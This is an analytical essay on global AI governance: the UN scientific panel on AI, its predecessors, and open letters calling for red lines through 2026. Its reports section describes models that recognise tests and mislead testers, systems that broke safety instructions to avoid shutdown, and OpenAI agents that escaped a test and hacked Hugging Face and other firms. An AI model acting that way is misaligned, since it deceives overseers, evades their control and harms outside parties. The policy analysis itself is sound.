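AI experts do not share a policy aim either. Some want to stop the development of the most powerful systems and others want to speed it up, so AI experts as a whole do not meet Haas's criteria for an epistemic community. The smaller group that studies how people might lose control of AI comes much closer, because its members largely share a causal account, research methods and a wish for stronger safeguards. But people who doubt the danger rarely make a career of studying it, so the group's agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among climate scientists. Critics tend to regard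 the group as an advocacy network with technical skills.

The history of the climate panel suggests that the proposal for an IPCC for AI did not come too early. When governments set up the climate panel in 1988, climate scientists had not agreed that people were warming the planet. The panel's first report, in 1990, left open whether natural variation could explain the warming so far. Its second report, five years later, found a discernible human influence. Experts who must write a text together have to say exactly where they disagree, which shows researchers what to study next. An expert panel can therefore help to create the agreement that Haas's theory requires, if the evidence arrives in time.

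### The French-Canadian plan of 2018

President Emmanuel Macron called for an "IPCC" of artificial intelligence in March 2018, when he presented France's AI strategy. That December, Canada and France announced plans for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which would bring scientists, companies, campaigners and governments together to assess AI and its effects on society.

The United States was the only member of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, to hold out against the panel. American officials worried that it would slow innovation and duplicate the work of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that had just adopted its own AI principles. By the time the United States joined in 2020, the plan had become the Global Partnership on AI, with 15 founding members and a secretariat at the OECD in Paris. Its experts worked in groups on subjects such as data governance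 and the future of work, and many ran practical projects.

The Global Partnership on AI did useful work, but unlike the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, it issued no regular assessment of its whole field, and China was not a member. In 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's own work on AI. The founders had weakened the proposal partly to bring in the United States, which had the most important AI companies, and few people outside the field had heard of the resulting institution.

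### The proposals of 2023

The idea came back after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In August 2023 Ian Bremmer, an American political scientist who runs a risk consultancy, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, published *The AI Power Paradox* in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. They wanted three separate institutions:

- a scientific body on the model of the climate panel, which would assess AI and its risks, look ahead, and consider policy solutions
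- arrangements between the United States and China to prevent an AI arms race
- a board of officials, like the one that watches over global finance, to respond when AI causes a crisis

In October 2023 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published a proposal for an International Panel on AI Safety by Bremmer, Suleyman and five others, including Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In this narrower version, independent experts would tell governments what AI could do, how dangerous it was and what was likely to come next. Several of the people behind the proposal led or had invested in companies that the panel would assess. They knew the technology well, but they also had a reason to prefer a panel that studied AI companies over an agency that inspected them.

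Bremmer is the clearest link between these proposals and the UN. In the same month, Guterres appointed him to the Advisory Body, which recommended a scientific panel also modeled on the climate panel, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). Minkara, a UN information officer, calls the present panel the "direct product" of that recommendation. The home page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI instead credits the Global Digital Compact, whose drafts had included a panel since April 2024.

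Neither account mentions Macron or the essay in *Foreign Affairs*. By 2023 so many people had proposed an AI panel modeled on the IPCC that nobody can show which of them persuaded the UN.

### The report commissioned at Bletchley

While others drew up plans for a panel, the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and funded an international assessment of the science of AI safety, which it asked Bengio to chair. It published the interim report in May 2024. Governments nominated the members of an advisory panel, which commented on the scope and the full draft, but the writers decided what to include.

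The foreword to the interim version by Bengio's team acknowledges that experts disagreed about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, especially of systems that nobody has built yet. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* lists large-scale unemployment and AI-enabled terrorism among the disputed risks. The full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025, and a second edition in February 2026.

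The Bletchley reports influenced the UN panel more visibly than the 2023 proposals did. Bengio now co-chairs the panel, and its first report cites the 2026 edition. His team also popularised the phrase "evidence dilemma", which became central to the panel's report. It means that policymakers risk choosing badly if they act before the evidence is clear, and acting too late if they wait. The Bletchley reports also showed that experts could publish a respected assessment without asking governments to approve the text.

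The Bletchley model's weakness was its legitimacy. One government had commissioned the work and chosen the chair, and about 30 countries took part. Countries that earlier AI initiatives had left out saw it as another project of the well connected.

### Resolution 79/325

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, sets out the terms of the UN panel. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, UN employees may not apply, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The panel publishes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, which it presents to the Global Dialogue, and shorter thematic briefs when it sees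 fit. The resolution covers only the non-military domain.

Governments argued most about their own role in the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to have a small role in running the panel and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides agreed that the panel needed protection from technology companies.

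They also wanted to protect the panel from the UN, whose agencies compete for money and mandates. Oweke writes that governments refused to give the secretariat to the UN's technology office and turned to a working group of many agencies. In practice, Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, and that same office coordinate the secretariat, and staff from two UN agencies take part. According to the panel's press releases, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

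The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had suggested that each working group report every six months and publish special reports on urgent topics. The Assembly kept the annual report, but the thematic briefs serve much the same purpose as the proposed special reports.

### The vote on the 40 members

The UN General Assembly had created the panel without a vote, but the appointment of its members on 12 February 2026 was contested. Guterres had proposed 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by two UN agencies and his technology office. The United States requested a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, as Digital Watch's *UN General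 Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports. The other 72 UN members did not vote.

The Inquirer quotes the American delegate, Lovelace, objecting to the "nontransparent" selection and saying that Washington would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes could influence. The panel can't make rules or even recommend them, so the United States would not be ceding any formal authority to it. But if Haas is right, experts who decide what counts as established knowledge influence the rules that follow, so a government that wants no international rules has some reason to worry about such experts.

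The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each, and the other countries include Burkina Faso, Iran, Israel, Russia and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Most members are computer scientists, but they also include a philosopher and Bengio's co-chair, Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The Assembly chose the members for balance as well as expertise, so they did not start out as an epistemic community. They might become one if the work leads them to share beliefs about causes and evidence.

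### What changed between the proposals and the panel

| | Climate panel (IPCC) | Proposals of 2023 | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | 195 member governments elect a leadership, which picks authors mostly from government nominees | Left open, though independent experts would lead | The General Assembly, from a list by the Secretary-General |
| Do governments approve the text? | Yes, the summary for policymakers line by line | No such step proposed | No |
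| Military uses | No special exclusion | No exclusion | Excluded |
| May it recommend policy? | No, though it assesses the options | It could consider solutions, but governments would decide | No, though it may describe options |
| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | Regular reports, with no fixed interval | One year |

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) gives the number of IPCC members, and Oweke the length of its cycle.

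The most serious loss was military AI, which the panel's mandate excludes. Bremmer and Suleyman had worried about an arms race, and the autonomous weapons talks would benefit from a neutral account of what the weapons can do. The exclusion probably made the resolution easier to adopt, since many states that oppose limits on their armies can accept a study of chatbots and jobs. But many AI systems have both civilian and military uses, so the boundary causes odd gaps. For example, the panel treats malicious uses of chemistry and biology as outside its mandate where they concern the military domain.

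The focus also became broader. A panel on AI safety would have concentrated on dangerous capabilities, whereas the UN panel must also cover the opportunities of AI, with subjects ranging from agriculture to minority languages. Many governments supported a panel only because of this breadth, since they worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about superintelligence. Readers who mainly fear a catastrophe will see it as dilution.

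Freedom from government approval could help or hurt the AI panel. Oweke notes that approval at the IPCC has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. At the July press conference, Bengio mentioned the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summaries and said that people who had seen it advised the AI panel to keep science and policy apart. He argued that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. An annual report would in any case be hard to produce if 193 governments had to agree on every line.

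Governments have not agreed to anything in the AI panel's report, so those that dislike its findings can ignore them without contradicting themselves. By contrast, diplomats who approve a climate summary can't easily dispute its findings at the next negotiation. But because AI changes within months, a fast report that governments may ignore is probably still more useful than a slow one they have approved.

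### The preliminary report

The panel had very little time to write its preliminary report. Its members first met in March 2026 and gathered in Madrid in April, and Ressa said they wrote the text in about a month and a half. The co-chairs briefed the General Assembly on 19 June, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published the report on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue opened.

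The panel's main findings concern the gap between what AI can do and what anyone outside the companies can check.

- Testing: companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and decide which results to share with government experts. Some models can recognise a test and mislead the testers.
- Control: no scientific method guarantees that AI agents, which act on their own to reach a goal, will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems broke safety instructions to avoid a shutdown.
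- Concentration: the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025.
- Evidence: companies and governments already use dozens of instruments to govern AI, but almost nobody has measured whether they work.

The panel also reports conflicting results without forcing a conclusion. American workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI have seen a relative fall in employment of about 15%, while Danish data show almost no effect. The members infer that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. This is plausible but not proved, since the results may differ because of the studies' methods and timing.

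Ressa called the text "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people had to accept it. Consensus does push a group towards claims that nobody strongly disputes. But the disclaimer requires less agreement than her remark suggests. It describes a "broad consensus" and does not require members to endorse every point, in nearly the same wording as the Advisory Body's 2024 report.

Reuters led with the danger, and The Express Tribune carried its story as *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). Bengio told Reuters that science "cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. An expert who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely could accept this, because the claim is only that safety has not been proven. This also allowed the panel to issue a warning while its members disagreed about the odds.

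Journalists at the launch were impatient with the ban on recommendations. One asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Another pointed out that climate scientists had described their problem for decades without much result. Bengio answered that the Global Dialogue has the political mandate and that scientists can argue for policies elsewhere, as he and Ressa both do.

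Describing and prescribing are harder to separate than that answer implies. The panel writes that a global fund for AI, which Guterres had proposed, "may help" poorer countries, and that national AI safety institutes may help to build expertise. At the press conference, Ressa called moving from policing individual posts to regulating the systems that spread them "the most urgent governance shift", which a government opposed to such regulation would take as a recommendation.

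### The thematic brief on loss of control

The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, as world leaders met in New York. It concerns an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system that has a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that permits this. Bengio said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

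The panel's members draw an immediate lesson about lapses in basic cybersecurity, which engineers know how to fix. They are more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done, problems that better passwords and firewalls would not solve.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, as options for governments. The panel also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, a term diplomats associate with the Security Council. The Advisory Body had avoided such language.

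On the same day, several members criticised "apocalyptic" talk about AI. A journalist had asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who, New Vision reports, had said that the people building AI think it "could kill us all" by 2030. Joëlle Barral, a panel member from Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio warned that if one side shouts loudly, the other can too. These remarks are consistent with the brief, which describes a real event without predicting an extreme one, but they show how differently members with different employers and histories can talk about the same evidence.

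### Criticism of the definition of AI

The most detailed criticism so far concerns one paragraph near the start of the preliminary report. *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares the panel's definition of AI with earlier official ones.

| Source | Where people appear in the definition |
|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | The objectives are "human-defined", and someone has "designed" the system |
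| OECD, 2023 | Objectives may be "explicit or implicit", and "designed" has gone |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Designed" returns, but not "human-defined" |
| UN panel, 2026 | Systems "perceive, learn and act", with no mention of objectives or designers |

Salvaggio argues that the change matters because other governments will borrow the definition. In Salvaggio's view, official language that treats AI as something that learns from experience obscures the role and responsibility of the people who chose the data and the goals. Salvaggio also thinks that warnings about extinction are free advertising for the companies, because they make the product sound immensely powerful.

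The first part of the criticism is largely right about the wording. Institutions do borrow definitions from one another, as the EU did from the OECD. The panel mentions people in the next sentence, which explains that models learn from human texts, images and code, but only as the source of the data.

The rest of the preliminary report answers Salvaggio's criticism better than the definition does. Salvaggio acknowledges that one passage blames harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions". The panel also writes that decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", so it is hard to argue that the panel is hiding the people responsible. The claim that the panel's warnings are free advertising for AI companies is weaker still, because the panel also complains at length about those companies' power and argues for outside testing.

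The panel does not appear to have answered Salvaggio directly. Two weeks before the article came out, Bengio told reporters that AI is not "some God-given thing" and that people develop it "under societal rules and incentives". If the members agree with him, they could restore the mention of designers to the definition in their next report, which is due for the Global Dialogue in May 2027.

### Money and independence

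Other critics question who backs the experts. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 work mainly for large American technology companies. Four people can't outvote 36, but they can influence a text that needs broad consensus. Excluding them would also have a drawback, since company staff know things about the strongest models that outsiders cannot check.

*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties matter because the panel's main asset is its reputation for independence. They do not show that anyone changed a finding, and the brief from that same week was critical of OpenAI.

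Part of the problem lies in resolution 79/325, which requires candidates, and later members, to disclose conflicts of interest but does not require the UN to publish those disclosures or explain which conflicts should exclude a person. Governments settle such rules for the climate and biodiversity panels in plenary meetings, but the AI panel has no plenary. The Assembly also gave the panel no new budget. It told the Secretary-General to support the work from existing resources and encouraged states, companies and foundations to contribute, provided their contributions are public. Governments wanted a panel free of technology money, but they left it to seek donors in a field where much of the private money comes from people who have invested in AI. They can change these terms when the Assembly reviews the Compact in its 2027–28 session, when it may also decide whether the panel continues.

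## Open letters and the call for red lines on AI

In September 2025, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa signed an open letter asking governments to agree on "red lines" for AI, meaning acts or uses of the technology that every country would prohibit. Ressa presented the letter in New York as world leaders arrived for the UN General Assembly. Ressa and Bengio joined the UN's scientific panel some months later.

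Campaigns such as Stop Killer Robots last for years, with staff who follow negotiations and argue with diplomats over wording. An open letter needs only a text and some signatures, so it attracts people who would not join a campaign, such as former presidents and the chief scientists of AI companies. A minister who cannot judge the research can see that many experts, some of them rivals, accept the same statement. Like a UN panel, a letter helps politicians who already want to act justify doing so. The text has to be short for hundreds of busy people to accept it, so speechwriters can easily copy it.

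A list of signatories is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Signing is easy, the organisers choose whom to ask, and readers can't see who refused. People may also sign the same words for different reasons. The model for open letters on AI is the manifesto against nuclear war that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued in 1955, which had only 11 signatories. Its most lasting result was the Pugwash conferences, which gave the scientists an organisation.

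### Two letters from 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had also released the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said governments should impose the pause if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. No leading company paused, and Musk was setting up his own AI company at the time.

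Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at MIT, interviewed early signatories of the pause letter and found that many had never expected a pause but had signed to draw attention to how fast AI companies were racing one another. The letter did better at drawing attention than at bringing about a pause. In April, 12 members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI law replied with their own letter. They thought some of the pause letter was alarmist, but they shared some of its concerns and asked for a world summit on AI.

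In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence, 22-word statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. They could all sign partly because it did not commit any of them to specific action.

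Two weeks after the sentence was published, Guterres cited the developers' own warnings when he spoke in favour of an AI agency. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the sentence aloud in her annual speech to the European Parliament and then proposed a scientific panel on AI. She said where the words came from, which is good evidence that the letter reached the top of an institution. But the letter had not called for a panel, and people had been proposing one since 2018.

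### Where the red lines came from

Proposals to ban some kinds of AI are older than either letter. In 2018 a group of experts and NGOs published the Universal Guidelines for AI, which included a duty to shut down any system that people could no longer control. The same year, the European Commission asked 52 experts to write ethical guidelines. One of them, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, was responsible for drafting red lines, and his candidates included autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by governments. Metzinger complained in 2019 that members from industry had objected to the phrase "red lines" and that the final text used only the term "critical concerns". Yet the EU's AI law, which governments approved in 2024, bans several uses of AI, including social scoring.

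These early lists mostly concerned what people do with AI. Once companies began to build more capable systems, scientists added things that a system might do by itself. The most important list came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of track-two meetings between Chinese and Western experts that began in England in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were among those who agreed on five lines. No AI system should:

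- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines

The other four red lines depend on the last one, because a regulator who cannot trust the tests cannot tell whether a system has crossed them. The main achievement was that scientists from both countries accepted the same specific prohibitions, which is much harder than agreeing that AI needs governance. They signed as individuals, though, and neither government was bound.

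### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The letter Ressa presented on 22 September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, is run by two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society. The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN* reported more than 200 signatories that day, and the news summary *Global Call for Binding AI Red Lines by 2026* also reported more than 70 organisations. By July 2026 the campaign claimed more than 300 people and 90 organisations.

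The signatories were well chosen for an appeal to the UN. They included Juan Manuel Santos and Mary Robinson, former presidents of Colombia and Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the international body that oversees the destruction of chemical weapons. Yao, Zhang and the Chinese AI company Z.ai also signed. So did employees of American companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton.

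The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* notes that other warnings about AI had not combined eminent names, enforceable rules and a clear deadline.

But the letter does not say what the red lines are. In notes published with it, the organisers give ten examples but say the campaign endorses none of them in particular, because scientists and diplomats should settle the definitions. Six concern uses of AI, such as letting it decide on a nuclear launch, deceiving people into thinking they are talking to a human, or generating images of child abuse. The other four concern how AI systems behave, and one of these nearly repeats the Beijing scientists' red line on systems that copy or improve themselves.

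Leaving the list of red lines open made the letter easier to sign. Someone who cares most about children's safety and someone who fears extinction could both support "red lines". But it also left the letter without a sentence for officials to copy, which letters are good at supplying. A diplomat who wanted to propose a prohibition would have found better wording in the Beijing statement, which had far fewer signatures.

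The organisers argue that red lines are the lowest common denominator among states, since even rivals want to avoid disasters that cross borders. Their precedents include the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese presidents that people should control nuclear weapons. Some of their other precedents are weaker. They say states have already adopted a red line against mass surveillance, because UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics opposes it. But the recommendation is not binding, so governments face no penalty for ignoring it, and several that endorsed it watch their citizens closely.

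The letter then became a campaign. In six months the organisers held six workshops in five countries and met diplomats from more than 20 countries. They report that the same six areas of risk, including loss of control, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, came up independently at every workshop. This agreement is encouraging for anyone who wants a treaty, but the results were not entirely independent because the same people convened all six workshops.

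One month after the Global Call, the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called on governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 850 public figures signed, including Hinton and Bengio, according to Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development*. Signatories also included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama and Joe Biden. The Global Call sets a deadline for an agreement but doesn't specify what governments should forbid. The Statement on Superintelligence does specify this, but it includes no forum, date or means of enforcement.

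### The letters and warnings of 2026

More appeals followed in the summer of 2026, so close together that it is difficult to separate their effects.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July | More than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates call for urgent preparation for AI's economic effects |
| 16 July | Nobel laureates and others issue a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons in Rome |
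| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its agents escaped a test and hacked at least two companies |
| 28 July | More than 1,300 employees of AI companies ask for help in building tools to slow AI development |
| 7 September | The UN's human rights chief calls for "agreed red lines" |
| 21 September | Twenty-two national and European leaders publish a call for control of the most advanced AI |

CMS's *'We Must Act Now'* (2026) describes the economists' appeal, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a way out of the dilemma between the labs.

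The Rome declaration came out of a three-day meeting at the Vatican that followed the pope's encyclical on AI. Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that more than 200 people took part, including religious leaders, nuclear experts and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) report in *AI for peace* that over a dozen Nobel laureates signed the declaration at the Capitol in Rome. The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) lists Santos, who also signed the Global Call, among the signatories.

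The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) is more specific than the Global Call. The participants wanted a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, "so that meaningful human control is maintained". Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 for autonomous weapons, and the declaration extends it to nuclear policy. The word "reckless" would let a government argue that its own integration is careful and therefore allowed, but the declaration also says that no automated system should ever take the final decision to launch.

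The laureates asked for weaker limits on self-improving systems than the scientists in Beijing had. The Beijing line required explicit human approval and help for any self-improvement. The Rome declaration would let an organisation start fully automated self-improvement if it could monitor the system and halt it if necessary. The laureates may have judged that the older line was close to failing. Two weeks later, AI company employees warned that they "could be close to automating AI research". The Rome participants also wanted governments and companies to make a coordinated slowdown possible through shared verification. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a think tank, called the declaration a useful starting point whose practical value would depend on what governments did with it.

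Senior executives also signed the employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The other letters mostly lacked such signatories. Willison gives the first total as 1,324 and mentions Pachocki and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The signatories asked only that the American government support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Clarke fairly calls this "vague", since the employees did not say who should slow down or when.

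The letter made a vague request, but it had a memorable title and spread quickly. A week later the American congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it, citing "the serious warnings from the people building them" (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). On 4 September the lawmakers behind three state laws on AI safety wrote that coordinated initiatives "to pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Their statement, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published, asked the companies to agree on a common arrangement for pacing. By December Amodei and Jared Kaplan were using the phrase in the titles of their own proposals.

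In his *HRC63* opening statement (2026) to the UN Human Rights Council on 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said he shared "the concerns of industry insiders" that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. He wanted the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to unite around "agreed red lines" with independent verification, but he did not say what the lines should be either. He also promised to write to the companies. The Global Call had addressed all governments, whereas Türk addressed the few that could stop the development of advanced AI, a more practical but less democratic audience.

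### What the leaders kept and what they dropped

Two weeks after Türk's speech, leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), "frontier" models being the most advanced ones. On 21 September it had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the German chancellor, the prime ministers of Canada and Singapore, and South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, who had sat on the commission that proposed the responsibility to protect. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them.

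France held its own meeting on 9 November, when Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 heads of government, company executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. He reused the name of his 2018 call on cyberspace. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies as signatories. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine of each. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, and the Japanese company Sakana AI was no longer listed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. Google and Meta did not, and neither did the United States, although its treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

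The table sets these two texts beside the Global Call.

| Demand | Global Call, September 2025 | Leaders' call, September 2026 | Paris declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | A warning that "meaningful human control" will become harder | AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" | Developers promise ways to shut down models "within their control" |
| Testing | Only in the organisers' notes, as safety audits | "Mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation | Common evaluation methods, with outside evaluators "where appropriate" |
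| Institution | Only in the notes, as a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency | UN members should "explore creating" one | "Exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Thresholds | "Shared thresholds" for all providers of advanced AI | States would meet when a model crosses one | None |
| Prohibitions | An international agreement on red lines | None | None |
| Enforcement | "Robust enforcement mechanisms" | Verification, by an institution that does not exist yet | Compliance with the standards of national authorities |
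| Deadline | End of 2026 | None | None |

The demand for human control was preserved best, though it changed. One of the Global Call's examples was a ban on developing systems that people cannot immediately switch off. In Paris, developers instead promised to build shutdown mechanisms, even for training and internal use, which goes further than most earlier pledges. But the promise covers only models "within their control". This qualifier probably refers to models that a company has released for anyone to download and run, which it cannot switch off. It would also exclude a model that has escaped, which is the case people worry about most.

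In September, the leaders asked companies for mandatory tests before release and for evaluators with enough access to assess the risks, although only a government can make a test mandatory. The commitment on testing that developers signed in Paris in November was weaker. They agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. A company that already lets in a few evaluators on its own terms could agree to this without changing anything. However, the signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, which would let outsiders compare companies for the first time.

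The proposal for an institution became weaker with each text. The Global Call's organisers had imagined an impartial body that would check whether companies followed the rules. The leaders kept its functions, such as setting standards and enabling verification, but suggested only that states explore creating it. In Paris, governments and companies explored only whether some mechanism for sharing information would be useful.

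Neither official text prohibits anything, although prohibitions were the Global Call's central demand. This is probably partly because of who signed. Most of the leaders govern countries with no frontier developer and could not have enforced a ban on companies in California or Hangzhou. The companies in Paris could have accepted limits on themselves, and at the Seoul summit in 2024 several had promised to define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable. The Paris declaration refers to that promise but sets no such level. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, which had helped to organise the Global Call, thought the result lacked teeth.

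The official texts dilute the letter in places but also add to it. Leaders added the reporting of serious incidents, which the Global Call does not mention, and help for poorer countries with testing and expertise. In Paris, governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. A letter signed mostly by academics and former officials cannot commit a company, so the signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic are a gain, and campaigners can now use accountability politics to hold both companies to what they signed.

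### The deadline

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not reached the agreement that the Global Call demanded and are not close to one. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that on 24 November Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, in effect setting a new deadline of late 2027. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so someone else will have to hold governments to it.

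The organisers had allowed for less than a finished treaty. They hoped that the scientific panel would describe clear and verifiable red lines and that the Global Dialogue in July would include a set of them in its outcome document. They also hoped that, by the end of the year, either the General Assembly would welcome the lines and invite negotiations or a group of willing states would start treaty talks. The panel chose loss of control for its first brief, and the co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue contained no prohibitions. The leaders' call comes closest to a statement by willing states, but it proposes exploring an institution rather than starting treaty talks.

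In November the organisers changed their approach. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that CeSIA and The Future Society wrote to the EU's leaders with another non-profit, Pour Demain. They asked the EU to fully enforce its existing law, build the capacity to check what companies tell it, and support an international Technology Stability Board, which Canada had proposed. Each request relied on an institution that already had some power or a proposal that a government already backed.

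There is still some demand for a global agreement. Uuk also cites a *Financial Times* report that the EU was renewing its push for one after the American midterm elections, and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker one while his country leads the G20. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts want a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Demands like that can help the moderates by making an agreement on testing look modest, but they can also make it easier for opponents to dismiss the whole movement.

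### How much the letters changed

Several studies address this question only indirectly. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. This counts against the common complaint that the extinction statement distracts the public from problems such as discrimination. But the participants read headlines rather than open letters, and the researchers measured their reactions immediately afterward.

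Polls provide weaker evidence of a letter's influence. Shortly after the pause letter, YouGov found that 69% of American adults supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Without a poll asking the same question before the letter, we can't tell whether it persuaded them or they would have agreed anyway. Researchers could measure the effect on parliaments more easily by counting how often members mention a letter, or the risks it describes, before and after its release. They would still have to account for the effect of other news, which was plentiful in the summer of 2026.

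Similar wording does not prove influence either. The leaders' strongest clause is on testing, which the Global Call's text leaves out. They could have taken it from the EU's AI law, the AI summits or the companies' own practices. The phrase "human control" is also weak evidence, since diplomats had been arguing about that idea in Geneva for more than ten years.

Unusual wording and explicit references are better evidence of influence. "Pace the frontier" is so unusual that the state lawmakers almost certainly took it from the employees' letter. The governments and companies in Paris listed the earlier work they were building on, including the leaders' call and the Seoul commitments, but did not mention the Global Call. Two signatories of the Global Call, Bengio and Nicolas Miailhe, who founded The Future Society, supported the Paris declaration on behalf of their organisations. They had a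 chance to influence it, but that does not show that they wrote any of it.

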